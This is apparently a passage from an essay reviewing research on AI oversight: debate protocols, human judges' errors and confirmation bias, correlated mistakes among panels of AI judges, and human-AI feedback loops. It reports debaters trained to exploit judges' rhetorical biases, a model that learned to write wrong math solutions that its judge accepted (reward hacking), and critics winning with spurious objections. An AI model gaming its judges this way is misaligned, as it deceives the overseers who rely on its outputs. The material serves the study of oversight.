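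Dai's most practical suggestion is that users let their own instinct and reflection check each other. When the two disagree, people feel confused, which he considers a warning. He came to this view after a reader told him that reflection is the dangerous part and that instinct keeps it in check, as when a grand theory of society recommends killing a class of people and someone's instinct is that this is wrong. Dai answered that gut feelings can't be trusted far from the situations that formed them.

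This is an independent check within one person, so it has the usual limits. Instinct and reflection can be wrong in the same direction, as when someone reasons towards a conclusion she already wants. One can also be so confident that it overrides the other. Dai doubts that the arrangement would withstand strong manipulation, and he cites Nazism and cults as cases in which other people overcame it. The bakery owner's instinct is to carry on, and her list of reasons supports doing so. An advisor might create a useful conflict by asking her the question about a stranger's bakery.

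### Why debate depends on the judge

In debate, which Geoffrey Irving proposed in 2018 with Christiano and Amodei, two AI systems argue opposing sides, a human judge picks the winner, and developers train the systems to win. Suppose one system argues that a bakery can repay a loan and gives ten supporting claims. Its opponent challenges the weakest, perhaps the forecast of spring sales. The first system then supports the forecast with ten more claims, and the opponent challenges one of those. After three rounds, the dispute has narrowed to one of 1,000 possible basic claims, such as how much the bakery took in last March, and the judge has to check only that one.

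The hope is that lying is harder than exposing a lie, because someone defending a false conclusion has to protect every weak point and an honest opponent needs to find only one.

If the judge makes systematic errors, however, the power to choose the point of dispute also helps a dishonest debater. Suppose the judge is wrong about a random 1 percent of basic questions, and the debater can steer the argument to any of 100. There is a 63 percent chance that the judge gets at least one of those 100 wrong. Asking the same judge again won't help, so a debate system has to avoid that question and settle the matter another way.

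### Letting a debater overrule the judge

In 2025, Hilton and Irving proposed a rule to make debate tolerate some of these errors. They assume that the judge is wrong on at most a small share $\varepsilon$ of questions and that nobody knows which ones. One debater, Alice, argues for a claim, and the other, Bob, argues against it. Bob may choose certain questions and replace the judge's answers to them with any answers he likes. If $R(x)=1$ marks the questions $x$ that he chooses, and $\mu$ describes how often each question comes up, he must keep to the limit

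$$\Pr_{x\sim\mu}\big(R(x)=1\big)\le\varepsilon.$$

If both debaters had unlimited ability, Alice could win exactly when she had an argument that survives errors on any $\varepsilon$ share of questions. The judge's real mistakes make up no more than that share, so if Alice's claim is false, Bob can use his allowance to correct them and then win the debate in the normal way.

Suppose there are 1,000 equally common questions and $\varepsilon$ is 0.2 percent, so Bob can replace two answers. If Alice's case against the loan rests entirely on one estimate of spring sales, Bob changes the estimate and wins. If she has three separate arguments, each sufficient on its own and each based on a different answer, Bob can defeat only two of them. Under this rule, Alice also loses when her claim is true but has too few independent arguments behind it, so her defeat doesn't show that the claim is false.

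Bob can't write down his choice for every possible question. Hilton and Irving suggest saving a copy of him before the debate and asking the copy, always from the same saved state, whether it would overrule the judge on a given question. Developers can test the copy on sample questions to check that it keeps to the limit. But the copy might have to work out a great deal in advance, which could be very hard. Hilton and Irving also expect that if the debaters had limited ability, the rule would protect only against errors that someone can describe efficiently.

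A reader asked how anyone could measure $\varepsilon$ when many questions have no answer key. One suggestion was to compare ordinary judges with teams that have more time and expertise. This would reveal errors caused by haste or ignorance, but not errors the teams also make. Another was to raise $\varepsilon$ until the AI stops making useful progress, then lower it a little. That would set $\varepsilon$ by how much caution still allows useful progress, which may have little to do with how often people are wrong.

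Hilton and Irving themselves point out that the choice of $\mu$ creates another difficulty. People may be wrong about few ordinary questions but about many of the strange ones that debaters reach when trying to win. Suppose $\mu$ describes a million ordinary questions and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 percent. Bob may then replace 1,000 answers. If those include every answer that bears on the bakery, Alice could never win, even with a true claim. Developers could instead let $\mu$ describe the questions that trained debaters reach, which they can observe. But then they have little reason to assume that the judge is rarely wrong, since the debaters may have steered towards those questions because people get them wrong.

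### Research that increased confidence in wrong answers

Experiments on simpler kinds of assistance show how a judge's existing beliefs can make assistance less effective. In 2022, a team led by Samuel Bowman reported that people who could talk to a language model answered difficult questions better than people or the model did alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalyzed these results in *Confirmation Bias* (2026) and suggest that some of them arose because participants answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. On questions of factual knowledge, participants who exchanged more than one round of messages with the model were less likely to be right than those who didn't.

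Suppose a person is sure of 40 answers out of 100 and is right about all of them, while the model is right 70 percent of the time on any group of questions. If the person accepts the model's answers to the other 60, they get 82 right, 12 more than the model alone, without catching any of its mistakes on those 60. If the model is right 98 percent of the time, the same strategy adds less than one correct answer per 100. It adds none if the model already answers the person's 40 questions correctly.

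Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments with questions that participants were unlikely to know anything about. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, and each had two possible answers. Participants knew that the AI was usually, but not always, right.

In one experiment, 192 people each answered four questions, then discussed them with an OpenAI model that had initially answered three of the four correctly. Participants' accuracy rose from 55 to 71 percent, still below the model's own 75 percent. Their trust in the model was somewhat selective. On average, the odds they gave to its answer rose about 4.5-fold when it was right and 2.2-fold when it was wrong.

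Half the participants had also read the model's arguments for both answers before the discussion. This did not significantly improve their overall accuracy, but they did better than the others on questions the model got wrong. An independent check matters most on those questions, although the comparison was not planned in advance and is therefore weaker evidence.

In 72 conversations, participants reached the right answer even though the model's initial answer was wrong. In 20 of these, the model gave the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, participants either noticed contradictions in the model's replies or combined several replies to work out the answer.

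The other experiment gave people much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. For each one, they read GPT-4's answer, which was right 75 percent of the time, then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half also received a list of points to investigate, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. A separate group of ten people did the research without help from AI.

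| Who answered | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 75% |
| People with GPT-4's answer and online research | 74% |
| The same, with GPT-4's list of points to check | 73% |
| People with online research only | 73% |

A participant who accepted all of GPT-4's answers without doing any research would have scored 75 percent. After their research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. Offering some of them 15 dollars for each right answer did not prevent this. Recchia and colleagues attribute the effect to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favor information that supports what one already believes. A participant might confirm one true statement in GPT-4's answer and conclude that the whole answer was right.

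Confirmation bias may not be the whole explanation. GPT-4 learned largely from text like that on the web, so it may have been wrong on some questions because the pages that are easiest to find are misleading. In that case, people who searched with an open mind would have found the same pages. The list of points to check was also poor, since experts judged that only about 40 percent of its suggestions were likely to help a non-expert. Recchia and colleagues say that their results apply only to the simple methods they tested and provide little evidence about the prospects for AI-assisted oversight in general.

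Two of the ten people who worked without AI scored 90 and 88 percent, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers. Two others in the group of ten scored 50 and 58 percent. With so few people, these differences may be due to chance. But the scores fit the advice to form a view before asking an advisor, since reading GPT-4's answers may have held back the best researchers as well as helping the worst.

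### Two debaters or one advisor

Most experiments on debate compare it with a single AI advisor that argues for an assigned answer, which is right half the time. In 2024, a team led by Akbir Khan gave debaters a text that the judges could not see. Debate helped both human and AI judges answer questions about the text, and more persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate. Stronger single advisors made judges less accurate, because judges agreed with them more often even when they argued for the wrong answer.

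Debaters who have read a text hidden from the judge can tell the judge things the judge couldn't otherwise know. In 2024, a Google DeepMind team led by Zachary Kenton tested AI judges on a wider range of questions. When the debaters had no information that the judge lacked, debate was not consistently better than having the judge answer directly.

Two more recent experiments used human judges with false beliefs about the subject. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 skeptics to judge factual claims about it. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used little-known scientific and technological developments and chose their 507 participants so that about half began with a false general belief about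 the topic. Human judges became more accurate after a debate in both experiments, but not after hearing from a single advisor:

| Experiment | Help | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63% | 70% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Single advisor | 61% | 60% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41% | 58% |
| Carro and colleagues | Single advisor | 51% | 49% |

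In the COVID-19 experiment, the single advisor was persuasive whether or not it was right. When it correctly contradicted a judge, the judge ended up with the right answer 75 percent of the time. When it wrongly contradicted a judge who had started with the right answer, the judge abandoned that answer 51 percent of the time. At these rates, an advisor's disagreements do more good than harm if it is right in more than about 40 percent of them. This advisor was right in only 37 percent, because it argued for assigned answers and the judges were already right more often than not. An advisor that argued for its own answers might well have helped them.

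Recchia and colleagues make a related criticism of the usual comparison, in which the advisor is wrong half the time. A judge who simply believes that advisor will be right half the time, which is easy to beat, whereas believing a real advisor works much better. When they wrote, they knew of no published test in which human judges using any such method did better than with a leading model arguing for the answer it favored. Neither Rahman and colleagues nor Carro and colleagues tested this.

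Judges were also far from reliable even after the gain that Carro and colleagues found. After reading arguments by Claude Opus 4.5, their accuracy at choosing the right one of two statements rose from 41 to 58 percent, but they could have reached 50 percent by guessing. People asked about a related point after the debate were also right 58 percent of the time. This is some evidence that the judges learned something more general, but the result was not statistically distinguishable from chance. Majority votes among judges did better, rising from 43 to 63 percent after the debate. Separate groups discussed the debate afterwards, but this did not make people more accurate.

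AI judges gained less from debate. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 percent when the researchers gave the model no particular beliefs, but it lowered the accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small model, from 72 to 48 percent. Carro and colleagues tentatively suggest that debate works best when the judge is less capable than the debaters but can still follow them. They also suggest that debate helps more by supplying missing information than by changing an existing belief. If so, the bakery owner would gain more from a debate about sale and leaseback, which she has never heard of, than from one about the 90,000 dollars.

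### Debaters that learn what judges like

In these experiments, nobody had trained the debaters to exploit the judges' weaknesses. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested what happens when a debater does so deliberately. They used language models to help write 68 debates based on detective stories with known culprits. One side accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In all but four, one side used a rhetorical trick: repeating an early impression, hiding a logical fallacy, using jargon or simply saying more. The 369 participants each judged one debate.

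On average, the tricks moved judgments 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them. The experiment was too small to establish the effect of any single trick. Liu and colleagues also kept only debates in which the trick moved at least one AI judge towards the side using it and moved none away, so ordinary rhetoric may have less effect. But if judges like those in Carro and colleagues' experiment were equally susceptible, a dishonest debater could bring them from 58 percent back down to 49.

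Speaking order mattered even more. Participants were right 63 percent of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, but only 41 percent when it spoke second. Developers can deal with this by showing each debate in both orders. Rhetoric is harder to balance, because a debater that has learned it will use it whenever it helps.

Fewer than a third of participants correctly identified the side using a trick, and they chose that side less often than the others did (48 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent). Participants who explained their decision by citing physical evidence were right 77 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for those who gave other reasons. Those who cited physical evidence may have been better judges to begin with, so telling everyone to look at it might not help as much.

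Training debaters to win puts much more pressure on a judge's weaknesses. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, studied this using math problems and a weaker AI as the judge. When they trained a model only to convince the judge that its solutions were right, its rewards rose while its accuracy fell, because it learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. When they trained it both to solve problems and to criticize the solutions, the judge remained much more reliable. The solver's best accuracy was 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent without a critic and 77.3 percent with training on correct answers. Accuracy also stayed near its peak as training continued, which matters more in practice because developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop.

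In early experiments without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won on almost every problem, whether or not the solution was right, because the judge was biased towards longer answers. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they also stopped the critic from explaining complicated errors fully. Kenton and colleagues think that a critic trained in this way will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict it. They also mention a similar experiment in which another team's critic, working on easier problems, learned to win with spurious objections.

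Kenton and colleagues could measure how well each restriction worked because math problems have known answers. In debates about whether to give up a business, there is no known answer to check against, so a critic that won too often by sounding thorough would have the same record of wins as one that was usually right.

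## Do several AI advisors check better than one?

The bakery owner could ask several AI advisors her question and see whether they agree. Developers often do something similar when they have a panel of AI judges vote on whether an answer is good. As with the assistants in amplification, a vote helps only to the extent that the judges make different mistakes.

### How many votes a panel is worth

A formula from survey statistics converts a panel of $n$ judges into an effective number of independent votes:

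$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}.$$

Here $\rho$ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. The average error of $n$ judges varies as much as that of $n_{\text{eff}}$ judges whose errors are uncorrelated. Nine judges count as nine if $\rho$ is 0, as one if it is 1, and as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.44), or about two, if it is 0.44. In that last case, ninety more judges would raise $n_{\text{eff}}$ only to 2.2, because it can never exceed $1/\rho$.

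The correlation of 0.44 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), which tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each judge picked the better of two replies. The majority was right 92.7 percent of the time, compared with a predicted 99.5 percent for equally accurate judges with independent errors. The best single judge was right 95.5 percent of the time, but nobody could have identified it without an answer key.

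Kohli's main test used 1,000 pairs of sentences. The judges had to say whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. All nine were right on 290 pairs and wrong on 51, and on 29 of those 51 they all gave the same wrong answer. A unanimous verdict was wrong 9 percent of the time, compared with about 0.02 percent if the judges' errors had been independent. When at least one judge dissented, the majority was right only 63 percent of the time, so a split vote is still a useful warning. The difficulty of the questions, which Kohli measured by how much human annotators disagreed, explained at most 14 percent of the panel's shortfall.

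Other panels have given similar figures. In *RoPoLL* (2026), the correlations among 13 judges imply that a panel of similar judges, however large, is equivalent to no more than 1.4 to 2 independent votes. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports the equivalent of about 2.6 independent votes from 21 combinations of model and prompt, yet that panel was more accurate than any of its members.

The effective number of votes doesn't determine how accurate a majority will be. Suppose judges A, B and C answer four questions, and consider two ways their errors could fall:

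| Question | Who errs in the first case | Who errs in the second case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and B | A, B and C |
| 2 | A and C | A |
| 3 | B and C | B |
| 4 | Nobody | C |

In both cases, each judge errs on two questions and each pair errs together on one. The correlations between the judges' errors are all zero, so the panel counts as three votes. But the majority is wrong on three questions in the first case and only one in the second. That one is the only question in either case that all three judges get wrong.

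In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) proves more generally that correlations between pairs of models cannot determine how often all of them fail. Chen gave 330 math problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on 17 problems (5.2 percent), so no vote among them could have produced the right answer to those. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted that all would fail on about 2 percent. On multiple-choice science questions, at least one model was always right, perhaps sometimes by luck. But when Chen removed the options from 79 of these questions, making them open-ended like the bakery owner's, every model failed on 10.

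### Do better models make more similar mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong. On a leaderboard with 71 models, the two chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected if they had picked wrong options at random. On another, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Models agreed more on wrong answers if they came from the same company, had the same architecture or were similar in size. More accurate models also agreed more, even after the researchers allowed for these factors.

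Random choice is a weak baseline, because some wrong options are more tempting than others and may tempt people too. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measures agreement between two models and, like Cohen's kappa, corrects for the agreement expected by chance given their accuracy. The measure uses the probability each model assigns to each option, not just whether its answer is right, so two different wrong answers count as a disagreement.

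Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Models in the more accurate groups were more similar to each other, and question difficulty explained little of this trend.

They also found that AI judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after accounting for those models' accuracy. One large Qwen model judged 71 percent of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct, but only 67 percent of a Llama model's. Yet the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions, scoring 51 percent to the smaller Qwen model's 41 percent. If the bakery owner asks one AI to check another's advice, the second AI may approve a mistake it would have made itself.

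Newer models' errors are also highly correlated. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of replies. Each model was right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as expected by chance. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three models count as only 1.4 independent votes. The errors of five small open models had a correlation of only 0.20.

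The figure of 7.7 is high partly because the models are accurate. If two judges each err on 8 percent of questions, both will be wrong on 0.64 percent if their errors are unrelated. By the joint-error formula, a correlation of 0.56 raises this to 4.8 percent, more than seven times as many. For judges who err on 35 percent of questions, the same correlation would only double the rate of shared errors. Correlation is therefore a fairer way to compare strong and weak models.

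Even the correlations can mislead if the answer key contains mistakes. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) searched seven benchmarks, including the one Hossain and colleagues used, for questions on which more capable models were less likely to agree with the key. The key was wrong on 95 percent of the 200 most suspicious questions. Altogether, they flagged 874 of about 19,000 questions, and the key was wrong or debatable on about four in five of those.

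A few wrong answer keys can make accurate judges look dependent on each other. Suppose 3 percent of the keys are wrong, and two judges each make real errors on 5 percent of questions, independently of each other. On about 90 percent of the questions with wrong keys, both judges will be right but marked wrong. Their measured errors will then have a correlation of about 0.33, although the true correlation is zero. Hossain and colleagues found that adding wrong keys barely changed their results, but they tested only weak judges, whose many real errors would hide the effect. Some of the apparent rise in shared errors among better models may therefore come from wrong answer keys.

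Wrong keys are unlikely to explain all of it. On a second set of questions, about safety, the three models matched the key only 71 percent of the time, and their errors had a correlation of 0.60. Land and Bikel also used GPT-5.4 to combine several strong models' opinions on which keys were wrong, so a mistake common to strong models could look like a mistake in the key.

### More copies, more models or more evidence

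The simplest panel is one model asked many times. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, gave 15 models 529 questions that called for rough estimates of quantities. Averaging 30 answers from the same model reduced the error by a median of 1.7 percent. If each model's answers had scattered evenly around the truth, the reduction would have been 74 to 79 percent. Three rounds of discussion among copies of a model reduced the spread of their answers by 93 percent but hardly changed the error they shared. A person watching such a discussion might mistake the growing agreement for progress.

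Combining different models can help more, but weak models may outvote a strong one. When Chen tried every trio from a pool of 15 models, the majority answer was on average 2 percentage points less accurate than the trio's best member on easier questions and 10 points less accurate on harder ones. But among models of similar accuracy, three different models did 2.7 points better on average than three answers from the best single model.

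Hossain and colleagues' panels show the same trade-off between accuracy and independence:

| Panel | Error correlation | Effective votes | Average judge right | Majority right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 0.20 | 2.8 | 66% | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 92% | 93.3% |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 0.44 | 1.9 | 89% | 90.0% |
| All 11 models | 0.19 | 3.8 | 78% | 91.5% |

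The full panel has the most effective votes, but the three strongest models are more accurate. Adding the five small models to the six strong ones seems to improve accuracy, though some of that gain may come from the scoring, because Hossain and colleagues counted ties as wrong and only the six-model panel can tie. On the safety questions, however, the full panel was the most accurate, at 71.3 percent compared with 68.0 percent for the three strongest models.

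A different kind of evidence may help more than another opinion. In *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, Shu (2026) had seven AI judges decide whether 3,241 computer programs were correct, and their majority was right 82.4 percent of the time. Shu then ran some tests on each program and let the result replace one vote on the majority's side. This raised accuracy to 85.6 percent, but it could change only 4–3 decisions, so it could not correct the 370 of the panel's 569 errors that had wider margins. Using the test results alone gave 87.6 percent accuracy, though the tests had an advantage because they came from the larger set that defined a correct program. Still, the bakery owner should give the wording of clause 14 more weight than a single vote when several advisors have misread it.

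### Why scores cannot reveal an error that every judge shares

Developers can see when judges disagree, so they might hope to find errors by studying the scores more closely. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that this cannot reveal an error common to the whole panel. Let $q(a)$ be the real quality of answer $a$ and $e_j(a)$ the error in judge $j$'s score. For any function $h$,

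$$\text{score}_j(a) = q(a) + e_j(a) = \big[q(a)+h(a)\big] + \big[e_j(a)-h(a)\big].$$

If every judge overrates long answers by a point, the scores will be the same as if the judges were unbiased and long answers really were a point better. As with human raters, disagreement reflects only the errors that differ between judges. Judges can therefore agree closely on a wrong score, and their average can be right even when they disagree widely.

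The problem gets worse when developers use a panel to pick the best of many answers, because the winner may be the answer that the judges overrate most. Under Afrin and Shihab's assumptions, the judges' errors inflate the winner's score on average by at most an amount proportional to $\sqrt{\log K}$, where $K$ is the number of answers. Choosing from 1,000 answers instead of 10 raises that limit by about 73 percent. Adding judges reduces the part of the limit that comes from their individual errors, but not the part that comes from errors they all share.

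*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that separates quality from the judges' shared biases without an answer key, and it reduced errors by up to 26.8 percent. The method adds the assumption that quality is the strongest influence the judges share, so it doesn't contradict the proof. If a shared preference for long answers were stronger, the method could score length as quality. When the assumption is in doubt, the researchers suggest using a small set of answers rated by people.

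Developers can solve the problem more directly with a few answers known to be correct. If a panel gives unanimous verdicts on 100 questions with known answers and 9 are wrong, developers can estimate that its unanimous verdicts are wrong about 9 percent of the time, give or take 6 percentage points. They can also check whether the panel tends to err in favor of long answers. Hossain and colleagues used about 100 trusted answers to choose between voting methods. The test questions need to resemble the ones people want to ask, because a panel's accuracy in arithmetic is a poor guide to the quality of its business advice.

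Another AI is a poor source of trusted answers. If it makes random errors, they will show up in every judge's measured error and look like a shared bias. If it has the same bias as the panel, the bias will cancel out and the panel will look accurate. Afrin and Shihab tried two AI judges from different model families as the standard. Their scores correlated at 0.42 on math problems but −0.21 on open-ended requests, where the choice of standard could largely decide which answers counted as errors.

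### When people make the same mistake

These studies compare models with other models, so they do not measure how often a panel shares the bakery owner's errors. Some also treat human opinion as the correct answer. In Kohli's main test, the right answer was whatever most of 100 annotators chose, and Kim and colleagues used human ratings as the truth when they tested how models match resumes to jobs. Such a study counts the models as correct when they all make the same mistake as most people, and it counts a shared AI error when the models are right and most people are wrong. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) acknowledges that some of the model errors it counts may be annotators' errors.

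Kohli estimates that ten human annotators carry 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, about twice as many as the nine models. This suggests that people's errors are more varied than the models'. But the majority's answer counted as correct, so the estimate leaves out any error that most annotators made.

Models' errors can be highly correlated with each other without being highly correlated with people's errors. If all the models have a bias that people lack, such as a habit of answering "no", a second model will not catch it but a person might. Two models whose errors have a correlation of 0.56 count as 1.3 independent votes, while a model and a person whose errors had a correlation of 0.2 would count as 1.7. Nobody has measured the correlation between models' and people's errors for decisions like the bakery owner's.

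A bank could test which mistakes AI models share with each other and which they share with loan officers. It could take 100 old loan applications from small businesses, remove the names, and ask several models and some loan officers to predict which loans were repaid. It could then check the predictions against its records. Those records would cover only loans the bank had granted, so the test could not identify good businesses that both the officers and the models would have turned away.

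## What happens to the check once people follow the advice?

A bank can compare its loan officers' errors with an AI's only while the officers still judge for themselves. After a year of working with the AI, they may have picked up its habits, and the comparison would then show both making the same mistakes. Similarly, suppose the bakery owner's advisor wrongly tells her that the personal guarantee in clause 14 is a formality. She signs, repeats the claim in an online forum for bakers, and later gives a thumbs-up to an AI answer that tells someone else the same thing. Her post may enter the next model's pretraining text, and her rating may enter its training on human feedback, so the next advisor could learn the error from her.

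### Agreement rises as the check weakens

Take again a person who gets 100 of 1,000 yes/no questions wrong and an advisor that gets 50 wrong, with unrelated errors. They disagree on 140 questions. Suppose that the person comes to share the advisor's view on some of those 140, chosen at random:

| Disagreements in which the person adopts the advisor's view | Person's errors | Agreement | Error correlation | Advisor's errors the person would catch |
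|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 86% | 0 | 90% |
| 40% | 80 | 92% | 0.32 | 54% |
| 80% | 60 | 97% | 0.73 | 18% |
| All | 50 | 100% | 1 | 0% |

The person has good reason to follow the advice, because they become more accurate at every step, but they also become less able to correct the advisor. As the two agree more often, the answers they agree on become less reliable, falling from 99.4 percent correct at the start to 95 percent at the end.

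People who follow the same advisor also pick up the same errors. If each person in a large crowd gets a different set of 100 questions wrong out of 1,000, then on the 50 questions that the advisor gets wrong, only 10 percent of the crowd is wrong at first, and a majority vote gives the right answer. When 40 percent of the crowd has adopted the advisor's answers, 46 percent is wrong and the majority is still narrowly right. At 80 percent adoption, 82 percent is wrong. The majority becomes wrong when adoption passes about 44 percent, and developers who then train a new advisor on the crowd's ratings will teach it the old advisor's errors. On the other 950 questions, the same process improves the ratings, because it reinforces the advisor's answers whether they are right or wrong.

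### An AI that enlarged a small bias

Glickman and Sharot (2024) tested several links of this loop in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*. Fifty people each looked at 100 sets of 12 faces, for half a second per set, and said whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half the sets were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53 percent of the time. The researchers trained an image-recognition network on these 5,000 answers, and it answered "more sad" for 65 percent of new sets.

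The network was slightly more accurate than the people, at 66 percent compared with 63, even though it was about five times as biased. It had filtered out some of their noise but increased their systematic error, seemingly because the labels were noisy. When the researchers used correct labels with a 3-point bias added, the network's bias stayed at 3 points. When they used random labels with the same slight lean, it always answered "more sad," the more common label, which is the best strategy for a network that can't tell the sets apart.

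Fifty new participants then judged 300 sets. They answered each one, saw the network's answer and could then change their own. They changed about a third of the answers that the network disagreed with. Participants in another group, who saw other people's answers, changed only 11 percent.

Their first answers also drifted. Before seeing the network's answer, they said "more sad" 50.7 percent of the time in the first of six blocks and 61.4 percent in the last, so they had learned the bias and were not just deferring to the network. The group that saw other people's answers did not drift. Participants' beliefs about the source mattered too. The share of "more sad" answers in the last block was 55.3 percent when the researchers presented the network's answers as a person's, and 54.6 percent when they presented people's answers as an AI's.

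In another task, participants estimated the percentage of moving dots that went right. An algorithm that overestimated by about 25 points raised their average bias from 0.6 to 2.7 points, while an accurate algorithm lowered their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. The two algorithms influenced participants equally by the researchers' measures, but participants thought the accurate one had influenced them more. They would therefore probably have underestimated how much they needed to correct for the biased one.

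The effect also appeared with a real product, the image generator Stable Diffusion, which showed white men in 85 percent of its pictures of financial managers. After looking at these pictures, participants picked a white man as the person most likely to be a financial manager 38 percent of the time, up from 32 percent. People who looked at abstract patterns instead showed no increase.

Glickman and Sharot did not test how long any of these changes last. They also ran only one round of the loop, in which a network trained on people's answers changed other people's judgments. They did not train a second network on the changed judgments.

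### Moral advice with and without reasons

People might be safer if an advisor had to give its reasons, since they could then reject bad ones. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, tested whether giving reasons changes the effect of advice. Their 1,269 participants judged the footbridge dilemma, in which pushing a stranger onto the tracks would save five people from a trolley. Each participant first read advice for or against pushing, either with or without an argument. The researchers attributed the advice to ChatGPT or to a "moral advisor", but ChatGPT had produced all of it. In December 2022, it had recommended pushing in some replies and not pushing in others, depending on how the question was worded.

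| Advice | Thought pushing was right after advice to push | Thought pushing was right after advice not to push |
|---|---|---|
| From ChatGPT, with an argument | 70% | 27% |
| From ChatGPT, without an argument | 77% | 23% |
| From a "moral advisor", with an argument | 75% | 18% |
| From a "moral advisor", without an argument | 78% | 19% |

The advice had a large effect, and it swayed people as much without reasons as with them. Krügel and colleagues suspect that people find dilemmas so uncomfortable that they welcome any way out. The experiment took about five minutes, and the participants' answers had no consequences. The researchers also excluded everyone who misremembered the advice or its source. This probably made the effect look larger by removing some people who had paid the advice little attention.

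The result still shows how developers could mistake an AI's opinion for people's. Most people think it is wrong to push the stranger, but if everyone in a survey had just read the advice to push, about three quarters would be in favor. Developers who used that survey to teach a new model about human morality would be teaching it the old model's advice.

### From single sessions to a whole society

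Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, argue that this loop will eventually make whole populations settle on false beliefs. In their mathematical model, $N-1$ people and one AI try to estimate an unknown quantity. The people keep taking noisy measurements. The AI combines their beliefs and reports the result back, and each person treats the report as new evidence, although it partly consists of that person's own earlier belief. Let $\lambda_1$ be the weight that the AI gives to each person's belief and $\lambda_2$ the weight that each person gives to the AI's, where 1 means trusting the other's belief as much as one's own. The group is certain to settle on a wrong value if

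$$(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2 > 1.$$

Each trip from the people to the AI and back multiplies the group's old confidence by the left-hand side. If that is 1.1, fifty trips multiply it by about 117, so chance errors in the earliest measurements outweigh all later measurements. If it is 0.9, old confidence fades and everyone approaches the truth. With 100 people, the group locks in once both weights exceed 0.1.

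That threshold looks easy to cross because the AI is assumed to add up people's beliefs as if each were separate evidence. If it averaged them instead, giving each of the 100 people a weight of 0.01, the left-hand side would equal $\lambda_2$, and lock-in would require people to trust the AI more than themselves. The theorem also doesn't determine how wrong the final value will be, so the error might be very small. Qiu and colleagues note that fact-checking and AI abilities that don't come from people would work against lock-in, but they leave open whether these would be strong enough to prevent it.

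In one simulation, 100 copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1 Nano, held opinions taken from Reddit. They repeatedly consulted an "authority", another copy that had only summarized the group's opinions. On all four topics, opinions converged near one end of the scale. But the copies received no new evidence, and one model played every part, so real people would probably converge less readily.

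Qiu and colleagues' real-world evidence comes from a year of conversations between 167,062 users and versions of ChatGPT. They measured the variety of ideas about morality, politics and religion in users' messages. On their main measure, the trend turned downward after each of the three model updates they could study, but over the whole period variety fell in conversations with GPT-4 and rose in those with GPT-3.5. When they followed the most active users individually, all six measures showed less variety after updates, but only two of these results were statistically significant. They call this evidence preliminary and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. A fall in variety also wouldn't show that people had become more mistaken, since people who give up false beliefs come to think more alike too.

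In *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026) argue that biases already compound from one generation of models to the next. They cite hiring experiments in which participants copied a moderately biased system's racial preferences almost exactly and resisted only when the bias was extreme, as well as studies that found more bias in newer models. Their article is a commentary, and they infer the compounding from these separate findings.

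Bias could grow between generations for other reasons, such as larger models learning subtler patterns from the same text. Not every bias grows, since the larger models in the omission-bias tests were less biased than the smaller ones. A direct test would train one line of models on feedback from people who use AI advisors and another on feedback from people who don't, then compare their errors after several generations.

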